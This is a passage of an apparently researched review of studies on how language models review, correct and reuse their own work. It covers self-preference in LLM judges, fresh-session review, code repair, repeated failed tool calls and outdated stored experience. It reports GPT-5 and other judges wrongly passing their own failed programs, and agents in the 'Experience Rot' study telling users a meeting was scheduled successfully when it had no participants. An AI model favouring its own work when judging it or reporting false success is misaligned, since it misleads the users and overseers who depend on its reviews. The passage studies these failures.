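Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the effect that remained after their control was often larger in bigger models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of its experiments comes close to a fresh-session review of a model's natural errors. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 coding problems, and each model then judged whether each program passed particular tests, 5,685 in all. The judge saw one program at a time, and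 the researchers already knew which tests each program had failed.

The self-preference ratio is the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures divided by the rate at which it wrongly passed the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives this ratio for six of the judges, and the equivalent ratio for failures by other models in each judge's family.

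| Judge | Verdicts correct | Ratio, own failures | Ratio, relatives' failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as other models' failures. That ratio is alarming, but the share of its own failures that GPT-5 passed depends on how often it passed other models' failures. If it wrongly passed 1% of theirs, it passed about 20% of its own, and if it wrongly passed 3%, it passed about 60%. The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 rarely makes this mistake with other models' code.

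GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot, since a strong model tends to fail on hard problems. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them. In the group misjudged most often, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, was 1.1 in that group and higher for easier programs.

This doesn't fully rule out a shared blind spot, because a model can miss a bug it wrote even when the bug is obvious to eleven others. Roytburg and colleagues' control deals with that problem better, but they didn't test GPT-5 as a judge. Pombal and colleagues came closer to that control in a test on medical conversations, where they looked only at criteria that GPT-5 and a comparison model had both failed. GPT-5's ratio was 1.3 against gpt-oss-120b and 1.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both are much smaller than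 20, though the "correct" verdicts in this test were decided by a majority vote of other models.

In the same study, the researchers asked each of the nine open-weight judges whether it had written each program. Among a judge's own programs, the ratio was 1.88 for those it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. This fits the recognition account, but it would also happen if a judge tends to claim programs that look correct, since it would pass those programs for the same reason. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the bias, because the ratio was still 1.48 when the researchers compared only the programs that each judge found most predictable.

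Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before giving a verdict. The two newer studies had different results. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results once they applied their control, and reasoning made the bias worse in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether answers followed precise instructions. When they raised its reasoning effort from the default to high, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, and its self-preference ratio rose from about 1.0 to 1.6, with wide margins of error. The model may still have become a better judge overall, because the ratio also rises if a judge corrects more of its mistakes about other models' answers than about its own.

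### Cross-Context Review and its correction

Unlike these studies, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compares a fresh session with the session that produced the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. It also planted five errors in each, 150 in total. In a program that counts business days, for example, it changed one comparison so that Saturdays counted as working days. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

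| Review condition | What the reviewer received | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The full history | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the prompt | The original prompt and the artifact | 23.8% |
| Same session, repeated review | The full history and the first review | 21.7% |

F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of reported problems that match a planted error, with recall (*R*), the share of planted errors that the review finds:

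F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A review that reports five problems and finds two of the five planted errors scores 40% on precision, recall and F1. If it finds the same two errors but reports ten problems, its precision drops to 20% and its F1 to about 27%, so a long list of guesses doesn't score well. Song's matching program, which compared locations and keywords, also counted real errors that nobody had planted as false alarms.

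The first version of the paper claimed that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. It averaged results over three runs but tested significance only on the first, where the advantage over a single same-session review was significant (*p* = 0.008). In the updated version, Song reports that neither this advantage nor the one over the review with the original prompt is significant across runs.

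Song also excluded one run because its provenance was uncertain, and the saved records don't contain the model's raw output. The average for a single same-session review rose from 24.6% to 27.1% between versions while the other three averages stayed the same, so the excluded run seems to have belonged to that condition. The averages imply that it scored about 20%. Excluding it reduced the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review from 4.0 points to 1.5, and Song no longer claims, as the first version did, that a fresh review beats an ordinary self-review.

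The fresh-session review's advantage over a repeated review remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.004). On code, the scores were 40.7% and 31.9%. Song concludes that someone who wants a second review should run it in a fresh session. The repeated reviews reported more problems per artifact (5.5 against 4.5) but matched fewer planted errors (1.1 against 1.4). If only the second review's list was scored, and the model left out problems it had already reported, that alone would have lowered the repeated reviews' scores.

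The reviews also differed in language, with the same-session ones in Korean and the fresh ones in English. Claude may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh sessions. But the matching program compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed correct findings written in English. Song says the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

It is also unclear how closely the same-session condition resembled a real session. Song describes running every review through a tool that starts with an empty context, so the "same-session" reviewer must have received the history as input. If the history arrived as a block of text rather than as assistant turns, it lacked the label that misled GPT-5 in Khullar and colleagues' tests, and the experiment would understate the benefit of a fresh session.

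### Planted errors and missing requirements

Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors on request, and it evidently knew, for example, that Saturday isn't a business day. Natural errors often come from something the model doesn't know or has misunderstood, and Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that a fresh session does little to help it catch those. Detection rates for planted errors may therefore overstate how well a fresh session catches natural ones.

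Song's comparison could overstate or understate the difference between sessions. When a model makes a real mistake, the conversation often contains the reasoning that led to it, and rereading that reasoning might lead the model to accept the mistake again. Planted errors have no such reasoning behind them, so Song's design may leave out part of what makes same-session review difficult.

Song used fresh sessions to check the draft of the paper itself, which provides a small amount of evidence on natural errors. The first session reported 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the results. A later one found ten problems with the references, including seven entries with invented or incorrect author names. Fresh sessions can evidently find real mistakes, including some that an earlier fresh session missed. But Song didn't run a same-session review for comparison or count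 the errors that remained. After these checks, the draft still contained the claims that Song later narrowed.

A fresh reviewer also lacks information it may need. Suppose the booking site's owner asked for confirmations in the customer's local time, but the module uses the office's time zone. The code could be clear, consistent and free of crashes, and a reviewer with only the file would have no reason to object, because the mistake is visible only when the code is compared with the original request.

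A reviewer could receive the requirements from the original prompt without the reasoning and the earlier verdicts, and Song's results give no strong reason to avoid this. Reviews with the original prompt scored 23.8% and reviews without it scored 28.6%, but the difference wasn't significant across runs. The experiment was also a poor test of whether requirements help, because most of the planted errors were of kinds that a reviewer could find without knowing the requirements, such as false facts and contradictions.

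### Using a different model

A reviewer model from another developer cannot favour its own style in the work, and it may not share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. Pombal and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing individual judges with a majority vote of five models from five families. On code, the vote reduced the self-preference ratio from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Both models were among the five voters, so a panel that excluded the program's author might reduce the ratio further.

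Part of the remaining bias comes from mistakes that the models share. On tests that every program failed, the five judges wrongly marked the same failures as passes more often than chance would predict. A second model's review therefore provides less independent evidence than it seems to.

It provides even less if the two models are related. GPT-5 wrongly passed gpt-oss-120b's failures about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models, and gpt-oss-120b was more lenient towards GPT-5's failures than towards its own. Some of that leniency may be because GPT-5's bugs are harder to find. Awuni and colleagues' results also suggest a preference for related models, though a much weaker one.

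The other model also has to be good at the task. The small Gemma 3 4B judged only 46% of the coding tests correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Having it review GPT-5's code would avoid GPT-5's self-preference, but the review would lose most of its value. Across the eleven models that Chen and colleagues tested, skill at writing programs correlated with skill at judging them at 0.90. If the model that wrote the code is by far the best coder available, a fresh session with it may be a better choice than a weaker model.

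Whether a review is worth running depends on how many errors it catches. Song's fresh sessions found an average of 1.4 of the five planted errors, or 28%. In the booking example, a ten-minute check that caught every error was worth running if the chance of an error was above about 8%. If the check catches 28% of errors, the threshold rises to about 30%. For a one-minute review with the same catch rate, it is 3%. Fresh reviews can be quick. Song estimates that they read about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 in a typical production session.

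This leaves out the effect of false alarms. Fresh reviews reported an average of 4.5 problems, of which 3.1 matched no planted error. Some of those may have been real, but someone has to check them, and an agent that acts on all of them without checking could break working code.

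## Correcting one's own errors and repairing one's own code

When an agent reviews its own work and decides something is wrong, it still has to change the work, and it may break parts that were right. Researchers call this process of review and revision self-correction. It is intrinsic self-correction if the model is only asked to look again and gets no new evidence, such as a test result or a person's comment.

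In 2023 several groups reported that models could improve their answers by criticising and rewriting them. That same year, Huang and colleagues found that models could become less accurate when they reconsidered their reasoning without outside feedback. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues also found this kind of self-correction unreliable, and noted that earlier papers had grouped quite different tests under one name. Tyen and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to finding the mistake, since models could often correct a faulty step once told where it was.

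More recent work has counted the damage as well as the repairs. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Zhang had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then reconsider, with the question and their first answer in front of them. The recovery rate *r* is the share of wrong first answers that a model puts right, and the harm rate *h* is the share of right first answers that it spoils. If a proportion *e* of the first answers are wrong, a revision changes accuracy by

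Δ = *e* × *r* − (1 − *e*) × *h*,

which is positive only when *e* is greater than *h* / (*r* + *h*).

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama 3.1 70B had a recovery rate of 35.0% and a harm rate of 5.4%, so revising would raise its accuracy only if more than about 13% of its first answers were wrong. Only 10.7% were, and the model corrected 122 wrong answers but spoiled 159 right ones. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. About 20% of its first answers were wrong, above its break-even point of 8%, and revising raised its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. The formula also means that revising can help a weak model and harm a strong one even if both have the same recovery and harm rates, because the strong model has more right answers to spoil.

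Revising lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Zhang tried five instructions on BoolQ, and the ones that urged a change most forcefully added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same whether a model revises many answers or none. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right ones wrong. OLMo-3-7B changed none, although only 533 of its 1,319 answers were right. It explicitly voted to keep 869 answers, and the software kept another 432 by default. OLMo's result looks more like self-anchoring than Phi's, but Zhang didn't have the models answer a second time without seeing their first answers, so OLMo might have made the same mistakes even without seeing them.

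### Reasoning models after they reach an answer

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and often check their work as they go. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often those checks change the answer. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-20b. Another model marked each candidate answer in the reasoning, and people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the marks. The researchers treated everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

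More than 90% of reflections kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 90% figure may overstate how often the models fail to correct errors, because many of the first answers were right and should have been confirmed. The share of wrong answers that reflection corrects would be more informative. For example, if 75% of first answers were right, a gain of 3 points would mean that reflection corrected a net of about one in eight wrong answers. That is still a small improvement for a step that takes up to half of the model's output.

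Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on reasoning texts cut off after one to six candidate answers. Training on texts with six answers rather than one raised final accuracy by about 4 points, of which only 0.3 came from later corrections and the rest from better first answers. Examples of reflection seem to have improved the models' problem-solving rather than their ability to repair their solutions.

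Other studies of reasoning text report similar results. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek-R1 kept checking after answering, it corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the format. Prompting models to explain why an attempt failed and consider alternatives could improve the result. In *FoE* (2026), 67.1% of the corrections models attempted within their first solution fixed the error. In later solutions to the same problem, most attempts only appeared to fix the error or left it unchanged.

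More capable models may not be better at correcting their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, because the errors stronger models still make are harder to correct. Harder errors would lower the correction rate even in a model with no attachment to its earlier answer.

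### The same error in the model's output and in the user's message

A model that leaves an error alone may be unable to recognise it, or may be able to and not do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the error was at the end of the model's own output and the model continued writing from there. In the other, the user's message contained the error and the model replied to it. If *A*(own) and *A*(user) are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer in each condition, then

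blind spot = 1 − *A*(own) / *A*(user).

For example, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from planted errors in school arithmetic 65.2% of the time when the errors were in the user's message, but 1.9% of the time when they were in its own output. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 97%. A blind spot of zero would mean that it recovered equally often in both cases.

Tsui tested 14 open models not trained as reasoning models and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table shows the average share of correct final answers on the three sets of errors. The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own output.

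| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's output | In the model's output, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Planted mistakes in school arithmetic | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistakes that language models really made in harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though it contains no information about what is wrong. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models were evidently able to fix many of these errors but didn't start to. Tsui attributes this mainly to training data that rarely show a model correcting itself.

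The effect of "Wait" also suggests that ownership isn't the whole explanation. A user's message calls for a reply, which gives the model an occasion to object. When the error is in the model's own output, no new message prompts a reply, and in Tsui's printed example the model stops after giving the wrong sum. Tsui acknowledges that the design changes the speaker and the position in the conversation at the same time, and so makes claims about conversational role rather than authorship.

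The benchmark also does not show that adding "Wait" is safe, because every item in it contains an error. On ordinary work, the word might lead a model to abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. Zhang's harm rate would measure this.

Closed models had the blind spot too. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, which recovered from almost every trivial error in a user's message but from only 42.7% of those in its own output. Reasoning models had either a small blind spot or a negative one, which means they recovered slightly better from errors in their own output than from errors in a user's message. When the error was in its own output, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer in 56.7% of cases. Adding "Wait" raised this to 90.2%, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3, reached 90.8% without it.

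This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models rarely corrected themselves. The results probably differ because Tsui inserted errors that the model might never have made and could often recognise. The models in Kang and colleagues' study made their own errors, often because they couldn't solve the problem. A reasoning model may therefore notice slips quickly but be unable to notice errors that come from misunderstanding the problem.

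Tsui's check on natural errors supports that explanation. He took mistakes that three small open models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into user messages. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The rest may be errors that the models couldn't catch wherever they appeared, which would agree with Roytburg and colleagues' finding that most apparent self-preference disappears after accounting for the judge's ability.

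Even the lower bound may be slightly too high, because moving an error into a user message also gives the model another attempt at the problem, which sometimes succeeds by luck. The check doesn't include a control in which the model simply answers the original question again. Studies of code repair have added that control, and it changes their conclusions.

### Repairing a failed program or starting again

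When a program fails its tests, a coding agent usually gets the program back with the test output and tries to fix it. Researchers have often compared this with making no second attempt, which credits the feedback with any improvement that came simply from trying again. Blind resampling, which gives the model the original task again without the failed program, is a fairer comparison. Olausson and colleagues observed in 2024 that repair was often no better than drawing more independent samples.

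In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python tasks. After a failed first attempt, the model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions. Under blind resampling, it saw only the task. In the placebo condition, it also saw its latest failed program and a notice that it was incorrect. In the feedback condition, it saw the program and a real test failure, with the input, the expected value and the returned value. The reflection condition added an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the end.

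| Condition | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Blind resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Feedback | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Feedback appears to raise the smallest model's result by 12.2 points compared with making no retry, but the result is 6.1 points lower than with blind resampling. Seeing the failed program made the two smaller models significantly less likely to succeed. At 7 billion parameters, the differences between conditions were not significant, but reflection used two and a half times as many output tokens as blind resampling.

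To find out why, Verma measured how closely the text of each attempt matched the previous one, on a scale where 1 means identical. When the model could see its failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries scored above 0.95, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. The model was mostly making small edits to a program that needed a different approach. Reflection reduced the similarity somewhat, and in both larger models it performed best of the three conditions that showed the program.

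The larger models copied about as much as the smallest one, but copying hurt their results less. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed program is closer to a working one, so a small edit is more likely to be enough. Results from a second family of models, DeepSeek-Coder, fit this explanation. Its 1.3-billion-parameter version solved only 20% of tasks at the first attempt, and seeing the failed program lowered its score by 13.8 points. The 6.7-billion version solved 61% and lost 4.5 points. Across six configurations, first-attempt accuracy closely predicted the size of the loss (a correlation of 0.96), though Verma warns that six data points are too few to establish a general rule.

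The scoring favours variety because a task counts as solved if any attempt passes the tests, and the attempts stop once one does. Eight different programs therefore have a better chance than eight versions of the same one. This rule is realistic for an agent with good tests, but an agent without tests would have no way to know which program to keep.

Verma concludes that the harm is specific to a model's own output, because showing the models solved programs from other tasks had no detectable effect. That control rules out a general effect of longer prompts, but it can't show that ownership matters, because a solution to another task gives the model nothing to edit. Showing that would require a condition with someone else's failed program for the same task, which the experiment lacks. Small models might stay just as close to such a program as to their own.

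### Failing code and facts about the failure

Verma found that real test output had no measurable benefit over the bare notice. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) looked at harder cases and separated the failing code from the facts about its failure. The study used three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 task-model pairings in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each condition allowed four new attempts, and a solution had to pass tests that never appeared in the prompt.

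In each round, İşcan took the model's best program so far, the one that had passed the largest number of visible tests. The facts were up to six test cases that this program had failed, with inputs and outputs. A placebo replaced these facts with the same number of general remarks about requirements. In every condition where the model saw the program, it was also told that its solution had failed and asked for a corrected, different one.

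| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Only the notice that its solution had failed | 23 |
| Failed program and facts | 26 |
| Facts without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and placebo remarks | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

Showing the failed program without facts reduced the number of solutions from 26 to 8. The notice alone can't explain the drop, since models that got the notice without the program solved 23. But the program also tripled the prompt's length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the code from that of the extra length.

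Adding facts brought the total back up to 26. The comparison with the placebo suggests that the content of the facts mattered, not just their presence (26 against 11, *p* = 0.004 after correction). But this advantage did not appear in a separate sample of 60 pairings, where the placebo did slightly better. Three solutions were found only with the placebo and one only with the facts. These counts are too small to overturn the main result, but they don't confirm it.

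At best, the facts only made up for the harm that went with showing the program. Blind resampling solved as many tasks, although one might expect it to do badly on tasks that eight attempts had already failed to solve. The two methods solved mostly different tasks, with only six in common, so splitting the attempts between them might solve more than using them all on either one, but İşcan did not test this.

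When İşcan divided the results afterwards, repair with facts beat blind resampling by 10 solutions where the old program already passed at least a third of the visible tests, but trailed by 8 where it passed none. This would fit the idea that repair works best on programs that nearly work. In follow-up experiments on such programs, though, the best forms of feedback only tied with a placebo that had no real content.

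These results still favour evidence from running the code over a model's opinion of it, but mainly because running the code shows whether the program passed. Every condition in Verma's study used the tests to decide when to try again, and blind resampling with no other feedback raised the smallest model's score from 56.6% to 74.9%. Zhang's models had no test results to work from, and asking them to reconsider often made them worse. İşcan also reports an earlier experiment in which a small model used a written rubric to choose among its own programs and did no better than random choice. It is less certain whether a detailed account of the failure helps much more than knowing that the program failed.

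### Failed tool calls that stay in the transcript

An agent's transcript also records failed commands. Suppose the booking agent calls a calendar tool with a badly formatted date and gets an error. Most harnesses leave the call and the error message in the context so that the model can learn from them. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether seeing the failed call and its error made six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, less likely to write the same call again.

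After a call failed, the models were more likely to make the same call again. Among four possible next calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models always picked the most probable next token, they produced that exact call in 19% of cases after the failure and never before it. The correct call also became more likely, since it usually shared most of its text with the failed one, but the failed call's probability rose much more.

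Gumaan separated the effect of the call's presence from the effect of the error message with a neutral record, which acknowledged the call without saying whether it had worked. If *P* is the probability of writing the failed call, the total change splits into two parts:

ln *P*(failure record) − ln *P*(no record) = [ln *P*(neutral record) − ln *P*(no record)] + [ln *P*(failure record) − ln *P*(neutral record)].

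For the largest model, the total increase was 13.9, of which 11.7 came from having the call in the context and 2.2 from the error message. Across the models, the call's presence accounted for 83% of the total. In a second test, with failed Python programs, the error message had a small effect in the right direction, but the effect of the program's presence far outweighed it.

The remedies that reduced repetition of failed calls removed the text of the call. Replacing it with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. A record saying only that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from the explanation. Longer or clearer error messages made almost no difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Error messages that quoted the call made repetition more likely, and Python's error reports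 do this by default.

Gumaan made the failed calls in these tests by altering correct ones, for example by dropping a required argument. Because the models didn't write the failed calls, they can't have been recognising their own style when they repeated them, and plain copying is the simpler explanation.

A separate experiment let one model, with half a billion parameters, work freely on 24 tasks. It again always picked the most probable token.

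| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the transcript | 42% | 31% |
| Left in, with an instruction not to repeat them | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Deleted | 33% | 80% |
| Left in, with exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failed call produced the most repetition because Gumaan's model chose its words without randomness, so restoring the original context led it to repeat the mistake. Blind resampling could still succeed for Verma and İşcan because their models chose words partly at random, and a second attempt at the same prompt could turn out differently.

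Less repetition didn't lead to more solved tasks, either. The instruction had the highest success rate, but its lead over the standard transcript was only four tasks. Many of this model's failures were unrelated to repetition. In 18% of its actions, it wrote ordinary prose where the harness required a call.

### Opening the same file in a later session

All of these experiments took place within a single task, usually minutes after the first attempt. The code-repair results may still transfer to later sessions better than Tsui's blind spot does. Tsui's models were continuing their own unfinished output, whereas a model in a new session starts from a user's request and finds the old work in a file. Verma put the failed program in the prompt with the task, so the model read it as input, much as it would read a file. If seeing a program is enough to keep a small model's new code close to it,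 opening the file weeks later should have the same effect, even if nothing in the context identifies its author.

The agent in the booking example would have a harder task than these models in one respect. Verma and İşcan told their models that the program had failed, but the booking agent has a note that time zones are handled, so it has to suspect the module before it can consider a repair. A test built from the customer's report would show the agent that the module fails.

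It is unknown how much seeing a failed program would narrow a current coding agent's choices. The largest model in the repair studies had 7 billion parameters, and at that size the harm from seeing the failed program was no longer significant. In SmolLM2, the only model family that Gumaan tested at more than one size, a recorded failure also affected the larger models less. If Gumaan's trend line continued, the effect would reach zero between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which models one includes, but Gumaan advises against relying on this extrapolation.

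Some indirect evidence comes from larger tasks. Gumaan cites an analysis by Yang (2026) of results on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench problems. Treating retries as independent overestimated the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points. Yang attributes this gap to failed attempts that remain in the context. But some of the gap would appear anyway, because an agent that fails a hard task once is likely to fail it again.

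Blind resampling takes little work for a twenty-line function but a lot for a module that other code depends on. An agent could limit the work by rewriting only the suspect function. It would write the new version from the requirements, in a context without the old one, and then run both against the same tests. The old function may contain fixes for undocumented problems, such as a workaround for one customer's calendar, and a rewrite would lose them without warning unless the tests covered them.

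## Repeating what worked before after conditions have changed

The repair studies gave models work that had failed. Agents that keep records between tasks mostly store work that succeeded, or seemed to, to reuse later. That work may contain an unnoticed error, or it may have been correct until conditions changed.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how three agents used their stored work. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned short driving trajectories, and one classified network traffic by type of attack. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini. For each new task, the software retrieved one to four past tasks with similar inputs and put them in the prompt with their stored outputs.

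The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. For the code-writing agent, they measured the resemblance with a program that detects plagiarised code. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copied the stored outputs, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. A further test with the driving agent gives better evidence that stored outputs influenced new ones. When the researchers retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the agent's stored trajectories with correct ones, its driving improved at once.

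Errors can spread when a wrong output enters memory, the agent imitates it on the next similar task, and the new wrong output enters memory too. The table shows each agent's success rate when it kept a fixed set of 100 to 180 records, when it added every output to that set, and when it added only outputs that matched the known answer.

| Agent | Fixed records | Every output added | Only correct outputs added |
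|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Network traffic | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

A working agent has no answer key, so the last column shows what a perfect filter could achieve. When a language model did the filtering instead, the hospital agent reached 31.4%, but the driving agent got 37.0%, which is worse than adding nothing. In the 2026 version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues suggest judging a record by how well the agent does on later tasks that use it, a signal that is easier to obtain. Deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results raised the hospital agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7%. This rule also depends on a good judge, and it lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged the results.

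Experience-following isn't specific to the model's own work, because the driving agent also benefited from correct trajectories it hadn't written. In these experiments, a record that was correct when the agent stored it remained correct, even in runs where the researchers changed the mix of tasks partway through.

### A calendar field with a new name

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's earlier work the same and varied whether it still worked. The agent used a small calendar, task list and mail client through tools defined in the style of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. A tool definition lists the fields a call can contain, and the model receives it with the user's request.

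In one example, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled a meeting and put the participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar required. The field's name then changed to "guests". When the user next asked for a "Security Review" meeting with Grace and Erin, the tool definition that came with the request listed "guests", but the agent still wrote "attendees". The calendar accepted the call, ignored the unrecognized field, and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event successfully. Without the earlier task, the same model used "guests".

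Xu and colleagues call it "experience rot" when an agent learns a correct way to use a tool, a change makes that way wrong without producing an error message, and the agent reuses it. The researchers built their services to behave this way, but real ones can too. They cite tests of five production interfaces, four of which ignored a field they didn't recognise. They also found that priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces to the to-do app Todoist and the lowest in others.

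### The three arms

Every service had two versions that differed in one detail. In the valid-experience arm, the agent did an earlier task and the final task on the same version. In the out-of-date arm, it did the earlier task on the other version. The third arm had no earlier task. The agent did the earlier task itself, and the researchers kept only its successful attempts. They ran each change in both directions so that the final task was not always on the harder version.

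The six models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash. The agent could always search the current documentation, which was either complete or incomplete. Complete documentation explained the fields and what their values meant. Incomplete documentation gave only the range of a number, for example that priority runs from 1 to 4, but not which number was the highest priority.

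| Documentation and change | No experience | Valid | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete; a number changes its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete; a field or value changes, and only the documentation lists the new one | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete; a field or value changes, and the tool definition lists the new one | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete; a number changes its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

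The first row shows why agents keep experience. Without it, they guessed. They always succeeded when the service matched their usual assumption that January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when January was month 0. Agents with valid experience didn't have to guess, but those with out-of-date experience did worse than those that guessed.

The 23% is hard to blame on misplaced trust, though, because the user had told the agents in the earlier task what the numbers meant on that version, and nothing they could read before the final call contradicted this. If the agents made a mistake, it was not opening the stored record afterwards, where they could have seen the wrong priority.

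The third row is better evidence of self-anchoring because the agent could see the current field or value, and agents without experience used it correctly every time. For the renamed calendar field, experienced agents used the old name in 65% of their first calls.

These were single, artificial changes, and larger benchmarks give less consistent results on whether old experience helps. For MCPEvol-Bench, Xu and colleagues altered 123 real servers and report that agents did worse on the altered versions, but that a memory module reduced the loss. In ProEvolve, records from earlier versions saved agents some tool calls but didn't raise their success rate, and in several settings lowered it.

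### Fewer lookups and false reports of success

When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it before their first call in every run. When a number changed its meaning, 70% of them did. Among agents with experience, whether valid or out of date, never more than 6% searched it first. About a quarter of experienced agents mentioned the earlier task in their reasoning or replies before acting, equally often whether or not the experience still applied. One GLM agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition but kept using it, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

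An agent that repeated an outdated call might have been following old documentation it had read during the earlier task, rather than copying the call itself. Xu and colleagues checked this for renamed fields and changed structures. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks the agent hadn't looked anything up, and it still repeated the old field in 61% of those runs, so the earlier call was enough to produce the repetition.

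An agent can also check its work after acting, by reading the stored result before it reports the task done. Experience hardly affected how often agents did this "read-back". With incomplete documentation, they did it in 33% of runs without experience, 32% with valid experience and 30% with out-of-date experience. Rates differed far more between models, as the figures for complete documentation and detailed tool definitions show.

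| Model | Success with out-of-date experience | Old usage in the first call | Read-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 70% | 80% | 53% |
| Inkling | 38% | 64% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35% | 61% | 0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 25% | 92% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 5% | 95% | 0% |

Qwen repeated its old usage more often than most of the other models but still completed every task, because it checked and corrected each result. Across the six models, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old form and then read back the result succeeded, while 183 of the 184 that used it without reading back failed. An average over these models is therefore a poor guide to any one of them, and two agents that defer equally to their earlier work can differ greatly in how much harm it does.

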